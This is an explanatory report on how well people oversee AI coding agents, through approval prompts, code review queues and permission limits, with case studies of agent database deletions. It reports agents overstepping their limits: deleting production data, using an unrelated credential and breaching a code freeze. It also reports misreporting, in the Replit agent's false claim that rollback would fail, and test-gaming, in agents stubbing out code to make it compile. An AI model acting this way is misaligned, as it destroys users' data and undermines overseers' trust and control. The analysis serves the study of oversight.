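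One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests. Another read them before deciding and called it exhausting. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

Many respondents said they look more closely at some requests than others, with 76.6% naming requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges and 63.6% naming unexpected requests. If these reports are accurate, the catch rate c is highest for the actions with the largest potential losses, and an average catch rate understates the value of approval. But in Anthropic's experiment, most testers let through planted commands of the kind people say they check. This suggests that people may intend to read every deletion closely and still fail to notice one after dozens of prompts.

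The survey relies on people's own accounts of their behaviour, which aren't quite consistent. While 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Salerno and colleagues found participants through professional contacts, social media and referrals, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented. The percentages show that experienced users differ a great deal, but they don't measure how many harmful requests any of them would catch.

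Counting refusals as successes is also a problem, because if an agent can reach the same harmful result another way, a refusal only delays it. One person interviewed refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the person couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals.

### Requests that nobody sees

A person can refuse only the actions that produce a prompt. For approval by a person, c is therefore a product of two shares:

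**c = share of harmful actions that lead to a prompt × share of those that the person refuses**

If half the harmful actions lead to a prompt and the engineer refuses 60% of those, then c, the share of all harmful actions the engineer refuses, is 30%. Products and their users both affect how many harmful actions lead to a prompt.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They found that these products tend towards one of two extremes: either the user answers frequent prompts, or a model decides and the user has little insight into its decisions or control over them.

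Users could not always tell which of the two applied. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner chose the setting "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. The only way they found to prevent this was to withdraw access to the tool. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode opened Gmail through the remote browser without asking, and Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions for that browser. Codex made this clearer by having a separate setting for automatic review, which was off by default, but the setting applied to every tool in the session.

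Michael and Roesner could not inspect these products' code, and the products change quickly. An email draft is harmless enough, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" and sees no prompt will reasonably assume that the agent hasn't done anything.

Users also remove prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. It says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules that allow almost as much. A seemingly narrow rule, such as one allowing any command that begins with `python`, still lets the agent run a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. And 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

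New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's usage data from early 2026. Anthropic interpreted this as trust building gradually. It also notes, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time. Some of the change may therefore come from users who always wanted fewer prompts and later found the setting that reduced them.

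Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it worked, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to replace approval in advance with watching and stepping in. That can work well against a slow mistake, such as an agent spending ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but it is a poor defence against a fast one. GitLab's engineer stopped the mistaken deletion after a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone.

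### When to ask

The timing of a request can also affect whether a person notices an error. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as planning a trip. When a result was wrong, most participants looked back through the steps for the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything that followed. An early error that nobody noticed until the end could waste the entire run.

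Zhou and colleagues treated this as a scheduling problem. Each check takes time, but finding an error late means searching and repeating more steps. Their model calculates which checkpoints minimise the expected total time, based on how long it takes to confirm a result, find an error and redo a step, and how often the agent gets a step right. Errors build up quickly over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only about 35% of ten-step tasks without an error.

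Forty-eight people tried the schedule on simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checking during the task, rather than only once at the end, reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 people preferred it. Almost all the benefit came when the error was early, where the extra checks reduced the time by about 29%. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%.

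Each check also took 38% less time, because people had to judge only the most recent steps. A shorter history may make errors easier to notice, but the main results are about time and preference, so they don't give a value for c. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, which would have kept participants alert.

The agent could also redo any wrong step, so it was enough to check afterwards. For the deletion of `orders-2024`, the check would have to come before the command runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Their schedule would then save time on ordinary work, and a separate list of dangerous actions would determine where the agent must stop.

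### When automation acts and then fails

Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines long before coding agents existed. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and ordered the automation in each by how much of the work it took over. The ordering was based on four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues had distinguished, ranging from acquiring information to implementing an action.

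More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce people's workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood less of what was going on. Both problems were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

A chat assistant already crosses that boundary when it suggests a command, because it has selected an action, even though the engineer still has to paste it. If the same pattern holds in software work, the shop's engineer began to lose track of the system when the assistant started choosing the commands, and giving an agent execution authority makes an existing problem worse. An approval prompt doesn't reverse this, because the agent still makes the decision that the engineer is asked to approve. Amazon's read-only incident agent stays closer to the safer side because it leaves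 the choice of action to the engineer on call.

These findings probably hold for software too, but the effect may be larger or smaller. Much of the research used laboratory simulations of control work, with a limited set of displays and responses. An engineer asked to approve a command usually has time to read the documentation, ask a colleague or try the command on staging, and can often roll back a bad release. But an agent can choose from far more actions than a simulated control system offers, and the engineer has to judge them from a line of text.

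The meta-analysis measured how well people perform after automation fails, which is slightly different from c because an approver has to recognise the failure before it takes effect. Its results are therefore more relevant to what happens when approval doesn't work. An engineer who has clicked through 50 commands without following them will probably take longer to find out what the agent did to production, and a longer outage increases S.

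### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies planted rare harmful requests in people's own work. Anthropic's study came closest, but each tester saw one dangerous command, in someone else's project.

A better experiment would recruit engineers at several companies and tell them that some of their approval prompts over the next three months might be fake. The program would occasionally replace a real request with a harmful one, such as deleting a database that has nothing to do with the task. If the engineer approved it, the program would record the answer without running anything harmful. The engineers would learn their results only at the end, because immediate feedback would train them.

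The researchers would need to vary the number of prompts separately from the share that are harmful. They could assign engineers at random to see 100 prompts a day or, with an automated reviewer handling the routine requests, only ten. Within each group, one prompt in 50 or one in 1,000 would be harmful. Over 60 working days, each engineer would on average see this many planted requests:

| | 100 prompts a day | 10 prompts a day |
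|---|---|---|
| **1 in 50 harmful** | 120 | 12 |
| **1 in 1,000 harmful** | 6 | 0.6 |

With 200 engineers, even the smallest cell would include about 120 planted requests, enough to distinguish a catch rate of 15% from one of 60%. The researchers should also count how many harmless requests people refuse, because an engineer who refused everything would catch every planted request but get no work done.

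If the catch rate depends mainly on the number of prompts, people are tired, and asking them less often should help. If it depends mainly on how rare harmful requests are, people have stopped expecting them, and asking less often would help only if a larger share of the remaining prompts were harmful. In that case, a better model could make approval less effective, because harmful requests would become rarer and people would be less prepared for them.

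Engineers who know about the experiment will probably be more alert than usual, so the results would be closer to an upper limit on c. If they still caught only about 5% of the rare requests, their approval would add almost nothing to an automated reviewer. If they caught 60%, their approval could add a lot, since auto mode missed 17% of real overreach in Anthropic's own tests.

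## Does faster production of code remove human review?

Code review usually gives a person more time and context than an approval prompt does. But agents that run more commands also finish more changes, so reviewers have more to review. If the hours available for review don't rise to match, either changes wait longer or how people review them changes.

### Review as a queue

Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the wait. Let λ be the average number of changes that arrive for review each day, and μ the number the reviewers could finish in a day if they always had work. The average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review, in days, is then:

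**average wait = 1 / (μ − λ)**

Suppose the shop's engineers produce 8 changes a day, and the shop sets aside eight hours a day for review. At 48 minutes per change, it can review 10 a day, so the average change spends 1 / (10 − 8), or half a working day, waiting and being reviewed.

The wait rises steeply as λ gets close to μ. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who took up such agents in early 2026 merged 24.0% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The same increase would raise the shop's load from 8 to 9.92 changes a day and its average wait from half a day to 12.5 days, even though λ would still be below μ. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells one of the agents. They counted merged changes but did not measure how closely anyone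 read them or how many defects they contained.

If agents double the shop's output to 16 changes a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing by 6 changes a day. After 20 working days, 120 changes are waiting. To stop the growth without adding hours, reviewers would have to spend less than 30 minutes on each change instead of 48. To restore the half-day wait, they would have to spend less than 27 minutes.

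The formula assumes that changes arrive at random around a steady average, that review times follow an exponential distribution, that the reviewers work like one person on one change at a time, and that no author gives up waiting. Real teams break all of these assumptions. Authors finish changes in bursts before a deadline, which lengthens the wait, and reviewers read faster as their pile grows, which shortens it, so the calculated waits are only approximate. But a team that receives 16 changes a day and can review only 10 will fall behind whatever the pattern of arrivals.

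### Ways out of the queue

The shop could add reviewers. A second eight hours of review a day would raise capacity to 20 and keep c, the share of harmful changes that review stops, unchanged. Someone would have to supply those hours, though agents may free some of them. A senior developer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that it was now possible to prompt the agent and then review pull requests while it worked.

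Smaller changes are easier to follow, but they don't fix a review overload by themselves. If the shop splits each of its 16 changes in half, it has 32 changes at 24 minutes each, which takes the same total time to review. It saves time only if reviewers spend less time per line on short changes.

The other options all change what a person checks. Reviewers can read less closely, which raises μ and probably lowers c. A team can have an AI model review some changes, and c then depends on the model and on the blind spots it shares with the agent. Or the team can merge some changes without review, which is harmless for a spelling correction but risky for a change to the payment code.

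### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

| | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
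|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase among the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI probably didn't cause all of it. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain is 1.46-fold. Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Whatever the cause, reviewers had more changes to review.

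The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without a comment. A reviewer who reads every line may find nothing wrong, so an approval without a comment doesn't prove careless reading. But reviewers would have had to become much quicker to give twice as many changes the same attention, especially as the changes were also getting longer.

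People at this company reviewed more pull requests than a year earlier, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 a year later. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The delays are roughly what the queue model would predict. Before the rise, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed the slow queue.

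Reviewers do not seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those the company had labelled AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the label. The decline in review therefore seems to result from the volume of pull requests, which affected all of them.

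### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. A rise would have suggested that more bad changes were getting through. They describe the merge rate as roughly flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been doing more work overall rather than fixing mistakes in those changes.

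This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If human reviewers had been catching many obvious, damaging errors, and the company had removed many of those reviews without an adequate replacement, some of the errors should have led to reverts.

An unchanged revert rate is weak evidence that review didn't matter. In the risk formula, the revert rate depends on p × (1 − c), which can stay the same when p and c both change. Suppose 2% of changes are harmful and reviewers stop 75% of them, so harmful changes that get through make up 0.5% of all changes. If the agents' code improves until only 1% of changes are harmful, but reviewers now stop only half of those, the result is still 0.5%. The company would have lost much of its protection with no change in the revert rate, and would find out when it gave the agents harder work.

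A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault and undo the change instead of writing a fix, and agents have made fixes easy to write. A security hole or a slow corruption of customer records can go unnoticed for months, and fewer people now read the code where they would notice it. A misplaced button and a lost database each count as one revert, so the revert rate contains no information about S.

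Even if the share of bad changes stays flat, losses can still grow. If the total volume of changes triples, so does the number of bad ones.

### Who reads AI-assisted changes in open source

Public repositories appear to show a much larger loss of review. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) compared pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same period. Among merged pull requests, 79.0% of those a person submitted with an AI agent's help had no review or comment from another person, compared with 19.8% of those submitted without AI.

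The difference was greatest for newcomers, who had written none of the project's existing code. Among pull requests made without AI, theirs received the most reviews, as one would expect. With AI, about 87% of newcomers' merged pull requests had no outside feedback, according to the paper's results section (its abstract says about 80%). These were merged after a little over four hours on average, compared with 3.7 days for newcomers working without AI.

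Gao and colleagues did not control for the type of task and suspect that many of the AI-assisted changes were easy. They also found that only about 2% of merged pull requests opened by an agent's own account lacked human feedback. Part of this contrast may arise because the count excludes comments by a pull request's author. When an engineer asks an agent for a change, the engineer's reading of it probably counts as outside feedback if the agent's account submits the change, but it doesn't count if the engineer submits it. Some of the 79% may therefore have been read carefully by the engineer who submitted them, but by no one else.

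Other studies of public code disagree about the size of the gap and, in part, its direction. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, report that most AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did happen. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. Averages over reviewed changes leave out the unreviewed ones, so these results can all be true if many AI changes are merged unread and the ones someone does read take more work.

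*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of their pull requests without detectable AI had a formal review by another person, the same as in early 2024. For pull requests with detectable AI, the typical rate was 8.1 percentage points lower. But that gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it.

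The paper's "fleet operators" group had a review rate below 30%, but even before agents arrived, only about half of the group's pull requests had a human review. Among repositories active throughout, the rate fell less, to about 40%. So agents seem to have increased the output of people whose work already got less review than most. A company that looks only at its average could miss this, because most of its engineers may be reviewing each other's work as before.

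### Do reviewers skim code they think an AI wrote?

An eye-tracking experiment gives little support to the explanation that reviewers simply trust AI code too much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files. Some passages carried a label saying that an AI tool had generated them, but people had written all the code. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so only the label differed.

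Participants looked longer at labelled code. The difference was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex 25-line passage. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the distance their eyes jumped between pauses did not change. That distance is shorter when someone reads line by line, so by this measure they did not scan the labelled code more closely.

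Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of those faults people found, so it is unknown whether the extra time raised c. No one in the experiment had a dozen other changes waiting either. The experiment shows how people read AI code when they have up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines, while the software company's records show what happened once reviewers had twice as many changes to review.

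Together, the two results make the queue worse than the number of changes alone would suggest. If AI-written changes took the shop's reviewers 20% longer, each review would take about 58 minutes instead of 48, and capacity would fall from 10 a day to about 8.3. Even at the original 8 changes a day, the average wait would rise from half a day to three days.

### The Bun port

At some volume, people can no longer read all the code that agents produce. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the port added 1,009,272. Sumner, the only engineer supervising the agents, merged it after 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the port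 used an unreleased Anthropic model, so his account is also an advertisement.

The time limit in the eye-tracking experiment worked out to about 7.7 lines a minute, which isn't a measured reading speed but gives a sense of scale. At that pace, one person would need about 2,185 hours to read the port, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. Reading nonstop for all 11 days, that person would have covered 12% of it. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, as much as about 170 people could read at that pace.

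Sumner read a lot of the code, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but he put most of his effort into checking the process. Two AI reviewers examined each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and he checked whether they were catching real discrepancies. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of the code. For example, when agents told to make the code compile replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones, he had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

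According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first version took about two days to write, and none of it compiled. Most of the remaining time went on getting it to compile and pass Bun's existing tests. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so the same ones worked for both the original and the Rust port. Sumner reports that the port passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, that no test was deleted or skipped, and that he made sure the tests were actually running.

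The tests missed at least 19 faults, all since fixed, and two of them suggest when human review might have helped. In one, a line of code looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust removes that kind of line from the version users receive, so an update the line was supposed to make never happened there. Someone comparing the two files could easily have missed it. In the other, an agent had left in a temporary value, with a comment describing it as a stand-in. The value cut the number of long file names the program could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. A person who read that comment would probably have asked about it.

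So far the port seems to have held up. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixes. But the count of 19 faults includes only those that people had found and reported by early July, less than two months after the merge.

The port is also a favourable case for not reading all the code, because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and years of tests recorded it. If the shop asks an agent for a new refund system, there is no earlier version to compare it with. Somebody has to decide what a correct refund is, and if the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

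### Amazon's retail incidents

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal Amazon document that named changes made with the help of generative AI among the factors in a run of incidents in the company's retail business. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on such changes. Amazon disputed this account, saying that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved code written by AI.

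The document and the denial conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change even if the tool wrote none of the code. Which description is fairer depends on what went wrong in each incident, which the public record doesn't establish. The dispute therefore can't show whether AI-written code had made Amazon's systems less reliable.

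The reported sign-off rule would make sense if senior engineers catch more errors, but it would shrink the pool of reviewers. Letting only senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes cuts review capacity for those changes from 10 a day to 5 if they supply half of the shop's review hours. If all 8 of the shop's daily changes are AI-assisted, the queue grows by 3 a day even at the old volume. The senior engineers would either delay changes or start approving them without reading them, as many testers did with approval prompts. The mandatory peer review that AWS introduced after the Kiro outage carries the same risk, though it doesn't limit who may review.

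Surveys of engineers or executives about whether AI-written code has caused outages measure what people believe, so they can't replace incident records. A respondent who hasn't traced an outage to a particular change may blame AI because it is the most visible thing that has changed, or say AI wasn't responsible because the company has spent heavily on it.

### Which records are missing

It is still unclear whether people now read each change less closely and whether more harmful changes reach production. Companies have records that could answer both questions, but they mostly don't publish them.

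For the first, a company would need to know how long each reviewer had a change open, how much of it they viewed, and whether their comments led to a correction. It could also measure c directly by planting bugs in a few changes and removing them before merging. It would need to take these measurements at both low and high review loads and compare them separately for each reviewer, since averages can hide a few people with very large outputs.

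For the second, it would need to trace every incident to the change that caused it and record who or what wrote that change, who reviewed it, how long the fault went unnoticed and what the incident cost. It should follow each change for at least a year, and count incidents per change as well as in total.

The cleanest test would randomly assign ordinary changes to AI review alone or to AI review plus a human reviewer with enough time to read them. Suppose 1% of the changes reviewed only by AI cause an incident, and adding a human reviewer would halve that rate. A company would need about 4,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough changes in six weeks and then wait to see which ones caused incidents.

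Rare disasters are much harder to study this way. If two in 10,000 changes cause a disaster, and human review would again halve the rate, the test would need about 470,000 changes, or more than five years of that company's average output. A team can't wait that long to find out whether its reviewers would stop a change that deletes the customer database, so it has to decide how much damage to let any single change do.

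## Does permission scope decide how bad an error is?

Supporters of access limits claim that an agent's permissions largely determine how bad its errors can be. In the risk formula, this concerns S, the average loss from a harmful action that gets through. Several recent deletions provide a rough test, because agents with similar access did very different amounts of lasting damage.

### Reach, reversibility and time to detection

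The loss from a harmful action depends on how much it affects, how much of that people can restore, and how long the damage lasts. For a deletion, this gives:

**loss = R × u + h × (d + r)**

R is the value of everything the action deletes, and u is the share that nobody can restore. Each hour of disruption costs h. Somebody notices the error after d hours, and the repair takes another r hours. Permissions directly limit R but affect the other terms much less.

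An agent's error can cause very different losses under the same permissions, depending on how well the shop can recover. Suppose an agent deletes the shop's customer database, worth $1 million, and each hour of downtime costs $500. If an engineer notices after ten minutes and takes another 50 to undo the deletion, the shop loses $500. If the engineer has to spend four hours restoring last night's backup, which lacks 0.1% of the data, the loss is about $3,100. Without any backup, the shop loses more than $1 million.

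Slow detection can also make a loss permanent, because the time allowed for undoing the deletion may run out before anyone notices. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 600 heads of information security by Trellix, a security vendor. Respondents said their companies took, on average, about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Most of the companies count agents as insiders, but the figures also cover careless and malicious employees. The slowest cases take longer than the average and are the most likely to outlast a recovery period.

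### How an agent deleted the PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging. In a post the next day, the founder wrote that the agent had destroyed the company's production data (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

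The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes.

The agent sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway checked that the token was valid and, without asking for confirmation, deleted the volume that held the production database. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The backups were on the same volume, so the request deleted them too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

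On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The answer is therefore weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The deletion request is better evidence, and Railway confirms receiving it.

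### How much data PocketOS recovered

Many reports of permanent loss rely on what Crane wrote before Railway had finished its recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) described a company working from a three-month-old backup, which was accurate at the time. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, but it cited Crane's account and did not mention Railway's later recovery.

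On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the restoration was "apparently in full". Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) says the customer is back "with all their data". It explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard.

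PocketOS got its data back within about three days, and probably all of it. Only Railway says it was all recovered, and it has an interest in saying so. But Crane had contacted lawyers and urged readers to reconsider using Railway, so his thanks for the recovery are some evidence for Railway's claim. In the formula, u ended up close to zero, and most of the loss came from the hours of disruption.

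### Changing one limit at a time

A narrower token might have stopped the deletion, depending on how it was narrowed. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be restricted to a single environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab admitted that Railway did not make the choice obvious.

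Crane seems to have been wrong about whether Railway tokens can be limited to one environment, but may have been right about whether they can be limited to certain operations. Railway's three kinds of token differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab does not describe one that can change domains but not delete storage. If Crane needed to change the live site's domains, a token restricted to production would have allowed that and still let the agent delete the production database. A token limited to domain changes would have blocked the deletion request, unless the agent then found a more powerful token.

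A delay before deletion could have limited the damage without changing the agent's access. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so with the same delay he could have cancelled the deletion after a short outage. Railway has since applied the delay to both kinds of request.

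A 48-hour recovery window can be too short over a weekend, though. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the chance to undo the deletion will have ended 17 hours earlier.

If PocketOS had copied its database to another provider every night, the agent would still have taken the site down, but the company would have lost at most a day of bookings and the time needed to restore the database. Railway's off-site copies offered similar protection, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

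Any one of these changes could have prevented most of the harm, but only the first restricts what the agent may do. A broad permission made the PocketOS disaster possible, but its severity also depended on how Railway handled deletions and backups.

### The code freeze at Replit

Nine months earlier, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to production. According to Fortune, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

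Much of the story comes from Lemkin's social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he wrote "should never be possible". The agent's explanation to Lemkin, that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, deserves as little weight as the PocketOS "confession".

The freeze failed because the agent could still write to the database. To enforce it, Replit would have had to withdraw that access until Lemkin ended the freeze. Masad announced two changes that reduce what the agent can reach: an automatic separation between development and production databases, and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

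The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function would not work in this case. Lemkin recovered the data himself and found that the agent was wrong. Fortune doesn't say whether he checked that every record was restored, but it reports no remaining loss.

If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given up on them, even though a usable copy existed. An engineer in this position should check with the database provider before relying on what the agent says about recovery.

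### Three cases with weaker evidence

In early 2026, Claude Code deleted a developer's production system, including its database and recovery snapshots. *Claude Code Nuked a Developer's Production Database and 2.5 Years of Records*, which summarises an earlier news report, describes the records as lost. It doesn't mention any attempt to recover them, so the loss may have been temporary, as it was at PocketOS.

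The next case, from July 2026, rests on one developer's Reddit post. Antipov (2026) recounts it in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer was redesigning part of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database. The agent had permission to run commands and to fix problems with the database's structure.

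The agent ran a command in Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of a database's structure. For this, Prisma needs a temporary "shadow" database that it can empty and rebuild. The agent gave it the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma then reset all 22 tables, using outdated instructions that left out two of them.

The agent soon reported the damage itself. Backups and other copies saved part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the rest.

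An engineer who saw a request to "compare" two structures might well have approved it. A rule against commands with "delete" in their name would not have blocked it either. Prisma responded by changing the tool. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that version 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. Madden is promoting the new version, but removing a dangerous function protects every user, including those who gave their agents too much access.

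In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The deletion wiped out hundreds of days of work, according to Aftonbladet's account as relayed in Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November into 2027.

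TV4's explanation changed during the day. It first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, then its programme director denied that an agent had acted on its own, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Finally, TV4 said its investigation had found human error and no AI involvement (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 has kept the details private, and nobody has reported what the agent was supposed to be doing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

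This case shouldn't count as an agent failure unless better evidence appears. It is still informative about S because TV4 says Mastiff's backup failed, so the editors have to start again from the raw footage whether a person or an agent deleted their work.

### Comparing the five cases

An asterisk marks details that rest on one person's account.

| Case | Task | Access held | Damage | Recovery |
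|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Product trial during a freeze on changes* | Could change the production database from development | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies* | Lemkin restored the data himself* |
| Claude Code, early 2026 | Not reported | Could delete production and its snapshots* | 2.5 years of records* | Not reported |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging* | Token for the whole Railway account, found in an unrelated file | Production database and the backups stored with it | Probably complete, within about three days |
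| Personal website, July 2026 | Redesign pages and fix the database's structure* | Live database and shell commands* | All 22 tables reset* | Partial, from backups and other copies* |
| TV edit, October 2026 | Unknown, and TV4 denies that AI was involved | Production server, according to unnamed sources | Finished edit of one season | None, though the raw footage survives |

In each case, the person or software that made the deletion had enough access to destroy most of what mattered, but the lasting damage ranged from almost none to the loss of the whole edit. The ability to recover what was deleted explains that difference better than permissions do.

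However, the table can't show that permissions generally matter less than recovery. It includes no case where an agent with narrow access tried to delete a database and failed, because rejected requests don't make the news. It also includes no cases of slow damage, such as an agent corrupting a few records a day for months.

### Access that nobody meant to grant

An agent can delete a database only if some credential or flaw lets it, so in one sense permissions decide the maximum damage almost by definition. In practice, teams need to know whether they can judge how bad an error could be from the permissions they have written down.

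At PocketOS, Crane had given the agent a task in staging and thought the token in another file could only change domains. But the agent could use any credential in any file it could read, and do anything that credential allowed. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found the same problem in its own agents, some of which used exposed credentials.

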